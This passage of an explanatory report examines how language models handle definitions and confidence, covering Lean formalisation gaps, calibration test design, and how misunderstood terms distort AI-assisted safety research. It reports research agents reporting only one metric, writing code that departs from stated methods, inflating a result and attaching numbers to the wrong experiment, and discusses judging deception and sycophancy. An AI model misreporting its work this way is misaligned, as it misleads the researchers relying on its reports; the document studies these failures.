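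By November 2026, the strongest models had almost stopped falling back on the usual meaning in the original task. Wu and Xiao report a nearly perfect score for GPT-6-astra on the same 1,244 "Redefine" items. GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning on 95% of them, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. No one appears to have rerun the hard problems from *Pitfalls of Scale* on newer models.

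Supplying the definition can also make a model's confidence more informative. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its confidence in each answer. On questions about real contracts, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence rose from 0.64 without a definition of the key term to 0.87 with a short explanation based on the contract. Some of that gain may have come from Jev getting different questions wrong.

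Explaining a term improved accuracy substantially only when the explanation came from the source. On the questions about invented workplaces, the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own explanation first, its accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. Asking a model to define its terms before calculating helps a reader see which definition it is using, but may not improve the answer.

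### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can write definitions and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular system among them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, mathlib, holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions as written, barring a fault in Lean itself. Lean cannot check whether those definitions express what the mathematician meant.

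Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. The error is in which numbers the statement covers, and requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero fixes it.

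Trying to prove the statement would reveal this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a slip changed the condition to "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so the statement would be true but empty, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A successful proof therefore does little to show that a statement is not too weak, although it is good evidence that the statement is not too strong.

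That matters for theorems whose definitions are too long to read comfortably. In October 2026, the company Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every basic building block of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. Xena considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a faulty definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker, and Axiom could still have proved it.

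Sometimes the formal statement is right but covers less than the paper. One of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The conjecture, a problem in algebra, had been open since 1960. Xena compared the paper with its Lean code and found that the main theorem in the code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the full conjecture.

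Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem in every such case would have been wrong about 13% of the time. This figure does not show how often a formal statement looks right but rests on a faulty definition. Nobody had yet checked the OpenAI papers systematically for such definitions, although Xena saw no reason to expect any.

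A formal statement can be narrower than a paper's claims and still establish the main result. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof of a single counterexample, while the papers also state that there are infinitely many. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, so the Lean proof covers the main result but not the further claim.

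Errors in definitions may spread as AI systems write more formal mathematics, since later proofs build on earlier definitions. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was written in 11 days. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that rushing it could do lasting damage.

Readers can apply a version of the recomputation test to formal definitions by trying a statement on cases with known answers, including zero and other extremes. This would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. To catch a statement that is too weak, they can check that some example satisfies its conditions and that familiar consequences of the intended theorem follow from it. If two people formalize the same definition independently, Lean can also check a proof that the two versions are equivalent, though both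 people may have misunderstood the definition in the same way.

A reader's confidence should depend on the statement as well as the proof. Someone who is 99.9% sure that Lean checked the proof correctly, but only 90% sure that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, should be about 90% sure that Lean has verified that theorem.

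## Is conceptual calibration distinct from factual calibration?

The claim that conceptual calibration is distinct from factual calibration may mean that conceptual and factual questions differ in nature, that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well on one kind, or that different processes in the model produce its confidence on each. These claims are largely independent. A model could be equally overconfident about definitions and birth years even if the questions differ in nature, and a single process could produce confidence that is well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on the other.

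Questions about meaning seem to differ from other questions, at least in degree. It is still unclear whether language models are worse calibrated on them, because the questions compared below also differ in difficulty, format and instructions.

### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, as "no bachelor is married" seems to be. They call it synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that nobody had managed to explain this distinction.

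"No unmarried man is married" is true by logic alone. "No bachelor is married" reduces to it only if "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man", so distinguishing conceptual from factual truths requires an account of sameness of meaning. Dictionaries don't provide one, since their editors only report which words already mean the same. Another proposal is that two phrases mean the same if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. But "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in ordinary sentences, assuming that every creature with one has the other, though they clearly differ in meaning. The test excludes them only if it includes sentences about what is necessarily true. Quine thought this made the explanation circular, because this kind of necessity makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic", meaning true by virtue of meaning.

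He also argued that evidence bears on groups of beliefs rather than on single ones. When an experiment contradicts a theory, scientists can keep any one statement by changing others, or give up any statement, even one that looked like a definition. For example, Putnam noted in *The Analytic and the Synthetic* (1962) that before Einstein, physicists could treat ½mv² as the definition of kinetic energy. Relativity replaced it with a formula that gives almost the same value at everyday speeds but one 24% higher at half the speed of light.

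H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that people who know the analytic-synthetic distinction apply it in much the same way to sentences they have never seen, which would be hard to explain if the distinction did not exist. If a man says his three-year-old understands an advanced theory in logic, his neighbors won't believe him, but they know what would prove him right. If he says his three-year-old is an adult, they will wonder what he means by the word. Quine himself later suggested a modest version of the distinction, on which a sentence is analytic if everyone learns that it is true by learning its words.

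A tester can measure calibration without settling this debate, because a difference of degree is enough. Researchers can likewise study the effects of height without a sharp line between tall and short people. Raters could score each question from 0 to 10 according to how people would settle a dispute about the answer. Lincoln's birth year would score 0, because people would consult records. The denominator of the false positive rate would score close to 10, because they would consult standards and expert usage. The number of species in a bird genus would fall in between, because it depends on both the birds and the classification. The tester could then check whether overconfidence rises with the score.

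A crude division into two groups would work even if the raters misplaced some questions. If a model is 15 points more overconfident on conceptual questions, and a tenth of the questions in each group belong in the other, the measured difference would be (0.9 − 0.1) · 15 = 12 points. Misplaced questions make a real difference look smaller, but they could create a false one only if the raters tended to misplace questions on which the model was unusually overconfident or underconfident.

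### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a concept

People can be sure of a judgment and still distrust the concept they used to make it. Nicholas Shea's *Concept-metacognition* (2019) distinguishes confidence in a single classification, such as chess being a game, from an assessment of the concept itself. For example, many researchers think the concept of innateness causes more confusion than it removes, which is a judgment about the concept rather than about whether any particular trait is innate.

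According to Shea, a person's concept can be unreliable because they know little about the category, because they often misclassify things, or because the category supports few predictions. We can predict less about someone from knowing they are a motorist than from knowing they are a priest, however well we understand both words. Asking a model whether its definition is right does not test for this third problem, since the model can be correctly certain of the definition of a term that supports few predictions.

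*Concept Appraisal* (Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether ordinary people assess their own concepts. Participants rated concepts on eight scales, including how sure they were that their beliefs about a category were true, how well they could explain it, and how likely its members were to share a newly discovered property. The ratings were reliable, and a single factor, how well people believed they understood the concept, accounted for four of the eight scales. People therefore seem to have something like a general confidence in each concept, but these ratings alone do not show whether that confidence is justified.

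In later experiments, reported in *Is Concept Appraisal Modulated by Procedural or Declarative Manipulations?*, Thorne, Smortchkova and colleagues (2022) taught people new categories, asked them to predict how well they would classify examples, and then tested them to compare the predictions with their performance. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

| What people learned | Categories | Predicted score | Actual score | Prediction plus lucky guesses |
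|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird families | 6 | 58% | 50% | 65% |
| Styles of painting | 2 | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| Invented ants with six features | 2 | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Invented ants with five features | 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% |

At first sight, people were overconfident about birds and underconfident about everything else. But someone who guesses between two categories gets half of the examples right, so a prediction of 38% is worse than guessing. Participants may have predicted how many examples they would recognize, without counting lucky guesses. If they expected to know a share k of the examples and guessed among n categories on the rest, their expected score would be

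k + (1 − k)/n

With this correction, the predictions for the paintings and the five-feature ants are almost exactly right, and those for the birds and the six-feature ants are too high. The apparent underconfidence may therefore come from how people understood the request. A language model could misunderstand it in the same way, so testers who use multiple-choice questions should ask for the probability that the chosen option is correct, counting lucky guesses.

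The experiments also suggest that people judge their concepts and their own future accuracy on different grounds. People overestimated their scores on bird families when they had seen each family's pictures in a block, but not when the families were mixed. Larger pictures of paintings raised people's predicted scores but not their test scores. Neither the order nor the size of the pictures reliably affected how people rated the concepts, but information about what causes a category's features affected some of these ratings. This evidence is modest because the final analysis of the bird experiment included only 41 people, and for a typical rating scale the data were only about three times as likely if picture order had no effect as if it had one.

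People are also poor judges of how widely others share their concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. After each answer, they estimated how many people out of 100 would agree. Their estimates stayed near two-thirds when actual agreement was anywhere from close to zero to 80%, and rose only above that. This resembles the hard-easy effect, because participants overestimated agreement most where it was lowest.

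When the same question appeared twice, participants repeated their answer 88% of the time. A person's consistency, like agreement among a model's samples, is therefore weak evidence that others would give the same answer. Marti and colleagues estimate that people hold at least ten to thirty measurably different concepts for even common nouns. They based this estimate on judgments of similarity and of features, such as whether a seal is graceful. Two people could answer such questions differently and still agree on which animals are seals.

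They report that two randomly chosen people agreed 50% of the time on average, with a range of 33% to 62%. The figures below 50% cannot be simple rates of agreement, because if a share p of people choose one of two options, a random pair agrees with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The finding about people's estimates does not depend on these figures.

### Comparisons by type of knowledge

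Bhattacharyya and colleagues labeled the tasks in their study of self-ratings as factual, procedural or conceptual. In results pooled over 12 models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best on factual tasks (AUROC 0.825), followed by procedural tasks (0.681) and conceptual tasks (0.642). These figures measure discrimination, so they don't show whether the models were more overconfident on one type of task than another.

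The labels also differ from the ones used here because they come from a scheme in education research that classifies terminology as factual knowledge. A question asking for the definition of the false discovery rate would probably be labeled factual. Conceptual knowledge in this scheme covers classifications, principles and theories. Only four tasks were labeled factual. The 28 conceptual tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the moral of a fable, and recognizing Japanese characters drawn with keyboard symbols. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

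Pooling easy and hard tasks can also raise AUROC. The factual group combined questions about the periodic table, such as which element has atomic number 1, with AA-Omniscience, on which the six main models got between 14% and 57% right. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with a confidence of 10 out of 10 and gets them all right, then answers 100 hard questions with a confidence of 7 and gets 20 right. Within each set, its confidence gives no information about which answers are right, but over all 200 questions its AUROC is 0.92.

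In a separate analysis, Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided much of this problem by calculating an AUROC for each model on each task. They used whichever of seven self-ratings worked best in each case and controlled for accuracy. Factual tasks still had an advantage of 0.085 over conceptual ones, about half the pooled difference between the best ratings for each type (0.16). This is reasonable evidence that models can predict their errors better on tasks that mainly require recall, but weak evidence about definitions, which often require recall too.

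Their experiments on abstaining include two tasks of nearly equal difficulty. They label AA-Omniscience factual and MultiNRC conceptual. MultiNRC consists of riddles, wordplay and cultural reasoning in French, Spanish and Chinese. The table shows each model's accuracy when it had to answer and how often it abstained when allowed to.

| Model | Accuracy, AA-Omniscience | Accuracy, MultiNRC | Abstained, AA-Omniscience | Abstained, MultiNRC |
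|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 22% | 20% | 53% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 21% | 55% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22% | 21% | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 56% | 1% | 0% |

Three of the models abstained about two to five times as often on the factual task, AA-Omniscience, as on MultiNRC, and they gained more by doing so. GPT-5.2 mini's accuracy on the questions it answered was 44% on AA-Omniscience but only 21% on MultiNRC. A separate conceptual miscalibration could explain this difference, but so could the prompts. The example question printed for AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and the one for MultiNRC does not. The models may have abstained more because of that instruction, rather than because they were better at recognizing the limits of their factual knowledge. MultiNRC also contains few questions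 about what technical terms mean.

The PhantomBench results for invented terms and entities do not point in a consistent direction either.

### Why a difference of 15 points is not enough

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 factual and 300 conceptual questions. Its average confidence is 90% on both sets, but it gets 85% of the facts and 70% of the concepts right. It is overconfident by 5 points on facts and by 20 points on concepts, a difference of 15 points. If its confidence varies little, the standard error of that difference is

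√(0.85 · 0.15/300 + 0.70 · 0.30/300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (If each set had five questions on each of 60 terms or subjects, and errors within each group of five had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise to about 5 points.)

The difference could still be due entirely to difficulty. Suppose both sets contain easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 60% of the time.

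| | Factual questions | Right | Conceptual questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 250 | 225 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 50 | 30 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| All | 300 | 255 (85%) | 300 | 210 (70%) |

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, whether they concern facts or concepts. If it states 90% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated on the easy questions and overconfident by 30 points on the hard ones. If the conceptual test set contains a larger share of hard questions than the factual set, the model will look worse calibrated on concepts only because of that difference in difficulty.

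Language models adjust their confidence to difficulty, but often by too little. On the lifespan questions asked by Michael and colleagues, stated confidence rose only a little over half as much as accuracy when the questions got easier. At that rate, a model whose accuracy was 15 points lower on one set of questions than on another would be only about 8 points less confident. It would therefore be about 7 points more overconfident on the harder set, even if the kind of question had no effect.

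Answer format can have an even larger effect. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models from 2024 the same 4,326 factual questions with and without four answer options. Adding the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and lowered its ECE from 0.450 to 0.037. A tester who compared multiple-choice facts with free-form definitions could therefore find a large difference in calibration even if the model would be equally calibrated on both in the same format.

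Calibration also varies across types of factual question. Without answer options, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.35 on questions about places and 0.53 on questions about numbers. This 18-point difference is larger than the 15-point difference in the invented example. If the factual set were mostly place names, the model would look badly calibrated on almost any other set by comparison, so the tester should include several types of fact and report the results for each.

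### A matched test

A better test would compare factual and conceptual questions that are alike in other respects:

1. Write the questions in pairs about the same term. For example, one question asks how to calculate the false discovery rate, and the other asks in what year Benjamini and Hochberg published their method for controlling it.
2. Give both questions four options, the same instructions and the same request for confidence.
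3. Estimate each question's difficulty from the share of other models that answer it correctly.
4. Match factual and conceptual questions of similar difficulty, even if they come from different pairs, and similar term frequency.
5. Put the matched questions to the model being tested, and compare its overconfidence on the two kinds.

Pairing keeps the subject and the frequency of the term the same. When the tester has to break up pairs to match difficulty, counts from an open text corpus such as Dolma can help keep frequencies similar. These counts are imperfect because a common term can have a rare definition. For example, the word "errata" is much more common than the definition software engineers give it. The tester should therefore also count how often the correct answer appears near the term, where practical.

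Testers should estimate a question's difficulty from other models' answers because the tested model's own answers depend partly on luck. If they chose conceptual questions that the model happened to answer correctly, its accuracy would probably fall in a new run, and it would look more overconfident. If the questions that are hard for other models differ from those that are hard for the tested model, testers can estimate difficulty from trial runs of the tested model, but they should score only fresh answers.

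The wrong options also need to be equally tempting in conceptual and factual questions. Someone who half remembers the false positive rate might choose FP/(FP + TP), but 1740 is not a tempting publication year for a statistical method. The tester can try the options on a weaker model and replace any that the model almost never chooses.

Faulty marking could also cause a difference, because answer keys for definitions are more often incomplete than keys for facts. If a marker rejected 18% of the correct definitions in a free-form test, a true accuracy of 85% would be measured as about 70%, which is enough to produce the whole difference in the invented example. Specialists should therefore check a sample of both kinds of answer without knowing the model's confidence.

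Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly in both a factual set and a conceptual set, matched for difficulty, frequency and format. Its average stated confidence is 80% on facts and 90% on concepts. Because accuracy is equal, the model is 10 points more overconfident about concepts, and the matched features can't explain the gap. The same result across several models and sets of terms would support the claim that calibration differs between the two kinds of question. If the model's confidence were the same on both sets, the difference seen before matching would have come from the matched features.

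At an accuracy of 75%, such a test would need about 300 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,200 of each kind for a 5-point difference. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that confidence varies little.

Matching questions by difficulty also removes differences that matter to users. If conceptual questions are harder, users will get more overconfident answers to them, even if difficulty is the only cause. Testers should therefore report results with and without matching. The unmatched comparison indicates how far to trust a model's confidence on ordinary questions, if the test questions are typical, and the matched comparison tests whether the kind of question itself makes a difference.

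A related test is to correct the model's confidence using only its factual answers, then apply the same correction to its conceptual ones. In the unmatched example, the factual answers would lead a tester to lower 90% confidence to 85%, which would still be 15 points too high for the conceptual answers. If the correction worked on both kinds of question, testers could in practice measure factual calibration alone. Kadavath and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would, since self-estimates learned from trivia were poorly calibrated on arithmetic and programming.

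### Testing for separate mechanisms

A difference in the matched test would not show that separate mechanisms produce confidence about facts and confidence about definitions. The loss-based theory of Nakkiran and colleagues describes a single mechanism for base models and does not distinguish facts from definitions. Under that theory, a model could be calibrated on facts and miscalibrated on terms just because the answer key defines the terms differently from most of the training text. Potemkin understanding does not settle the question either, because it is a gap between stating a definition and using it, not between facts and concepts.

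Shea's account suggests a more direct test. If people have a general confidence in each concept, doubt about a concept should lower their confidence in every belief that involves it. For example, someone may know that physicists discovered the Higgs boson in Geneva but feel unsure of it because they have little idea what a Higgs boson is.

A tester could look for the same pattern in a language model by adding to the prompt a note that experts disagree about the denominator of the false discovery rate. The model would then state its confidence on three questions, each in a separate conversation. The table shows how its confidence should change if it only draws the logical consequences of the note, if it has a general confidence attached to the term, or if the note makes it more cautious.

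| Question | Logical consequences only | General confidence in the term | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the false discovery rate for these counts? | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| When did Benjamini and Hochberg publish their method for controlling it? | No change | Falls | Falls |
| What is the sensitivity for these counts? | No change | No change | Falls |

The question about the publication year is the most informative, because its answer does not depend on the denominator. If confidence fell on that question but not on the one about sensitivity, the model would appear to have something like the general confidence that Shea describes. The tester should repeat the experiment with many terms and include a comparison note that casts doubt on a single fact, such as the publication year, to check that this doubt does not spread in the same way.

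Even that result would not show that confidence about facts works differently, since a model might also have a general confidence attached to each person or place. The best evidence for separate mechanisms would be one change to the model that alters its confidence only in definitions and another that alters its confidence only in facts, which psychologists call a double dissociation. One change alone is less convincing, because it might just affect the questions on which the model's confidence is easier to change.

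The familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found are a good starting point because they are not specific to one kind of entity. A tester could strengthen the "known" signal and compare the effect on matched questions about facts and definitions. Similar increases in confidence would suggest that confidence about both depends on a shared familiarity signal. If confidence rose only for facts, the tester would then need to find a signal that affects only definitions.

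## What misunderstood terms do to AI-assisted safety research

Safety researchers use language models to read papers, choose metrics, write code, label transcripts and summarize results. A model that misunderstands a term can introduce a wrong definition at any of these stages, and the study can then reach a wrong conclusion even if the rest of the work is correct.

### Where a wrong definition enters a study

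A model that reads papers has to notice when a term has an unusual meaning. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of lying by AI agents, accepted a judge model only if its "false-positive rate" was at most 15%. The caption of the paper's results table defines this rate as the share of the judge's lie labels that people rejected, which is usually called the false discovery rate. Suppose 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain lies and a judge catches all 40. If 15% of its lie labels are wrong, it has wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 960 transcripts. If it has a 15% false positive rate in the usual sense, it has wrongly flagged 15% of those 960 transcripts, or 144, and 78% of its lie labels are wrong. A model that summarized the threshold without the caption would make the requirement look much looser than it was.

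*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how AI systems choose metrics. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning studies and write them up. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of colored shapes, and two equally reasonable metrics. One metric gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colors. The researchers then corrupted some of the test labels so that one metric gave a lower score than the other, which allowed them to detect whether a system reported only the higher score.

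Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering of the two. When the color metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In 16 of its 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric and reported something else, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. The systems chose metrics arbitrarily and often ignored definitions the researchers had supplied.

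Newer agents also choose unsuitable metrics. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 68.1% of the 800 runs, the agent chose a metric that did not reflect the research objective. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 was supposed to measure the error of a prediction but instead measured how much technology adoption differed between companies of different sizes.

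That percentage probably overstates misunderstanding. On 70 of the 100 tasks, the agents saw only some background and an open question, while the grading drew on the measure used in the published paper. An agent could reasonably interpret the question differently and choose another measure. The labels also came from a judge model. Its overall agreement with experts was good, but Fei and colleagues do not report its agreement on metrics separately.

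Errors also enter when an agent turns a definition into code. Fei and colleagues found that the code differed fundamentally from the stated method in 72.1% of runs. In another of their cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 10 to 100 picomolar as the normal level of free zinc in a cell, then simulated healthy cells with 0.46 picomolar. Its simulated cancer cells had up to 602 picomolar, so it reported a 1,300-fold increase. With a baseline in the range it had cited, the increase would have been at most about 60-fold.

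Rerunning code may not reveal an error caused by a misunderstood term. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 collections of code and data from research agents and found mismatches between claims and code in 28. In eight of those, the code still reproduced the reported numbers, even though it didn't do what the accompanying paper claimed.

At the last stage, a model summarizing results can attach the wrong name to a correct number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for each number would have accepted at least 87% of these. Many may be bookkeeping slips rather than misunderstood terms, but they mislead readers in the same way.

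### A judge that counts every false statement

Suppose a safety team has 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent. In 40 of them (4%) the agent deceives the user, and in another 200 it says something false by mistake. The team uses a judge model to flag deception, but the judge treats every false statement as deceptive. It flags 240 transcripts, for a deception rate of 24%, six times the true rate. Adding judges that use the same definition doesn't correct the estimate, because they all flag the same 240 transcripts.

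Now suppose the judges have the right definition but make random mistakes on 5% of transcripts, independently of one another. One judge reports

0.04 · 0.95 + 0.96 · 0.05 = 8.6%

With three such judges, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them make a mistake on the same transcript:

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The majority therefore gives about 4.7%, close to the truth. The table also shows how well each set of labels agrees with the correct ones. Kappa corrects this agreement for chance.

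| Judges | Reported rate | Flags that are wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more, counting every false statement | 24% | 83% | 80% | 0.23 |
| One, with random errors | 8.6% | 56% | 95% | 0.58 |
| Majority of three, with random errors | 4.7% | 15% | 99% | 0.91 |

Voting corrects random errors because different judges mostly make them on different transcripts. When the judges share a wrong definition, they all get the same 200 transcripts wrong, and voting can't correct those errors because the judges agree.

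A confidence threshold fails for a similar reason. If the team discards labels with less than 90% confidence, it mainly loses transcripts in which it is unclear whether a statement is false. An obvious honest error is a clear case of deception under the judge's definition, so the judge labels it deceptive with high confidence and the team keeps the label.

Suppose instead that the judge were calibrated about the term, and gave a 70% probability to the broad definition and 30% to the narrow one. It should then be about 70% confident that each honest error counts as deception, and nearly certain about each deliberate lie. Even though the judge would still favor the wrong definition, the team could set a threshold of 90%, which would remove the 200 honest errors and leave 40 deceptive transcripts among 800, a rate of 5%.

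The broad definition also distorts comparisons between models. A new training method that halves honest errors but leaves deception unchanged lowers the reported deception rate from 24% to 14%, so it appears to reduce deception. A method that halves deception but leaves honest errors unchanged lowers the rate only from 24% to 22%. With 1,000 transcripts before training and 1,000 after, that two-point drop is about the size of its standard error, so the team could easily miss a real improvement.

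*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) argues that many tests of honesty really measure accuracy. MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says when it is under no pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. A test that treated every false statement as a lie could have made larger models look more honest.

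### How much real judges share their errors

Real judges fall between the two extremes in the example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

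Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. In the deception example it is 1, and any number of judges is worth one. About half of the errors that all nine models shared came from calling a pair of sentences contradictory when most people did not, which is what an overly broad understanding of "contradiction" would produce. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so judges may share fewer errors on clearer material.

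Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than any single judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than adding another prompt for the same family. But it doesn't help if both families learned the same wrong definition.

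### Agreement between judge models and people

Published tests often find that AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, two researchers initially agreed on 90% to 92% of responses, and the best of three AI judges matched the final human labels on 94%. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), which covers a social game, agreement measured by kappa was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and the AI judge.

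Results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, vary more. The judge in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) agreed with individual people on whether an answer was sycophantic with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.93. In *PersistBench* (2026), kappa was 0.54. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.63, on a task where people agreed with one another only 75% of the time.

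These studies also use "sycophancy" to mean different things. The judge in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* decided whether a response suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. *SyPS* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if it validates the user's framing or conclusion, but not for empathy alone. A response could pass one test and fail the other, so a model that combined the rates from both papers would be averaging different quantities.

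A judge that is reliable on one term may be unreliable on a closely related one. When the judge in *Talked Out of the Truth* labeled the type of drift in a piece of reasoning, instead of labeling the answer as sycophantic or not, its agreement with people fell to a kappa between 0.28 and 0.48.

Agreement also depends on which transcripts people check. The judge that counts every false statement agrees with the correct labels on 80% of the 1,000 transcripts, similar to some of the figures above. It would score 100% if the team validated it only on deliberate lies and entirely truthful transcripts, so the validation sample has to include honest errors.

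Some researchers have tested whether a judge can distinguish deception from honest mistakes. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used a rubric that excludes ordinary errors, and their judge matched people's deception labels with an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases that the judge finds.) In *LH-Deception* (2025), an expert checked 16 of a judge's verdicts and agreed with 15. The judge had correctly classified an arithmetic slip as an honest mistake, and a figure inflated tenfold and backed by a false formula as falsification. This is a small sample from one long interaction, but it shows that a judge can make the distinction.

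People sometimes disagree about these terms too. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labeled 600 scenarios for deception. They agreed almost perfectly in most subjects, but in education their kappa for the models' responses was only 0.55, because simplifying for a student can look like deliberate vagueness. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, found that 48% of the definitions provided in benchmark papers were contested, and that alignment benchmarks often had this problem.

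Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why deception is especially difficult to label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This includes a poker player's bluff but not a stick insect's camouflage. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the insect. It is also unclear whether a model playing a dishonest character is deceiving anyone, and a prompt that seems to induce a lie may instead have changed what the model believes. The labels therefore depend on claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from a transcript.

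### Is conceptual work harder to check?

The choice of a definition is harder to check than most parts of an experiment. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* classifies research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Most science has no single number to improve, but experiments and mathematics expose many of its mistakes. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue about the work, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

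He puts several parts of AI safety in this last group, including threat models, attempts to define terms such as agency, and safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mistakes in this work may also do more harm. If an error spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, developers can try again, but an error in a safety case could lead them to release a dangerous system.

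By this standard, deciding what should count as deception is conceptual work even in an otherwise experimental study, because measuring the 1,000 transcripts can't establish that honest errors should be left out of the count.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that AI-run safety research could produce convincing but wrong assessments even if no AI tries to sabotage it. One reason is that an overall assessment has to combine studies whose errors may be related. Suppose each of ten studies has a 10% chance of using a wrong definition. If those chances are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten are wrong, but if one model supplied the definition for all of them, the chance is 10%. The paper adds that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers tend to miss.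 These are arguments about future research programs, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect would be.

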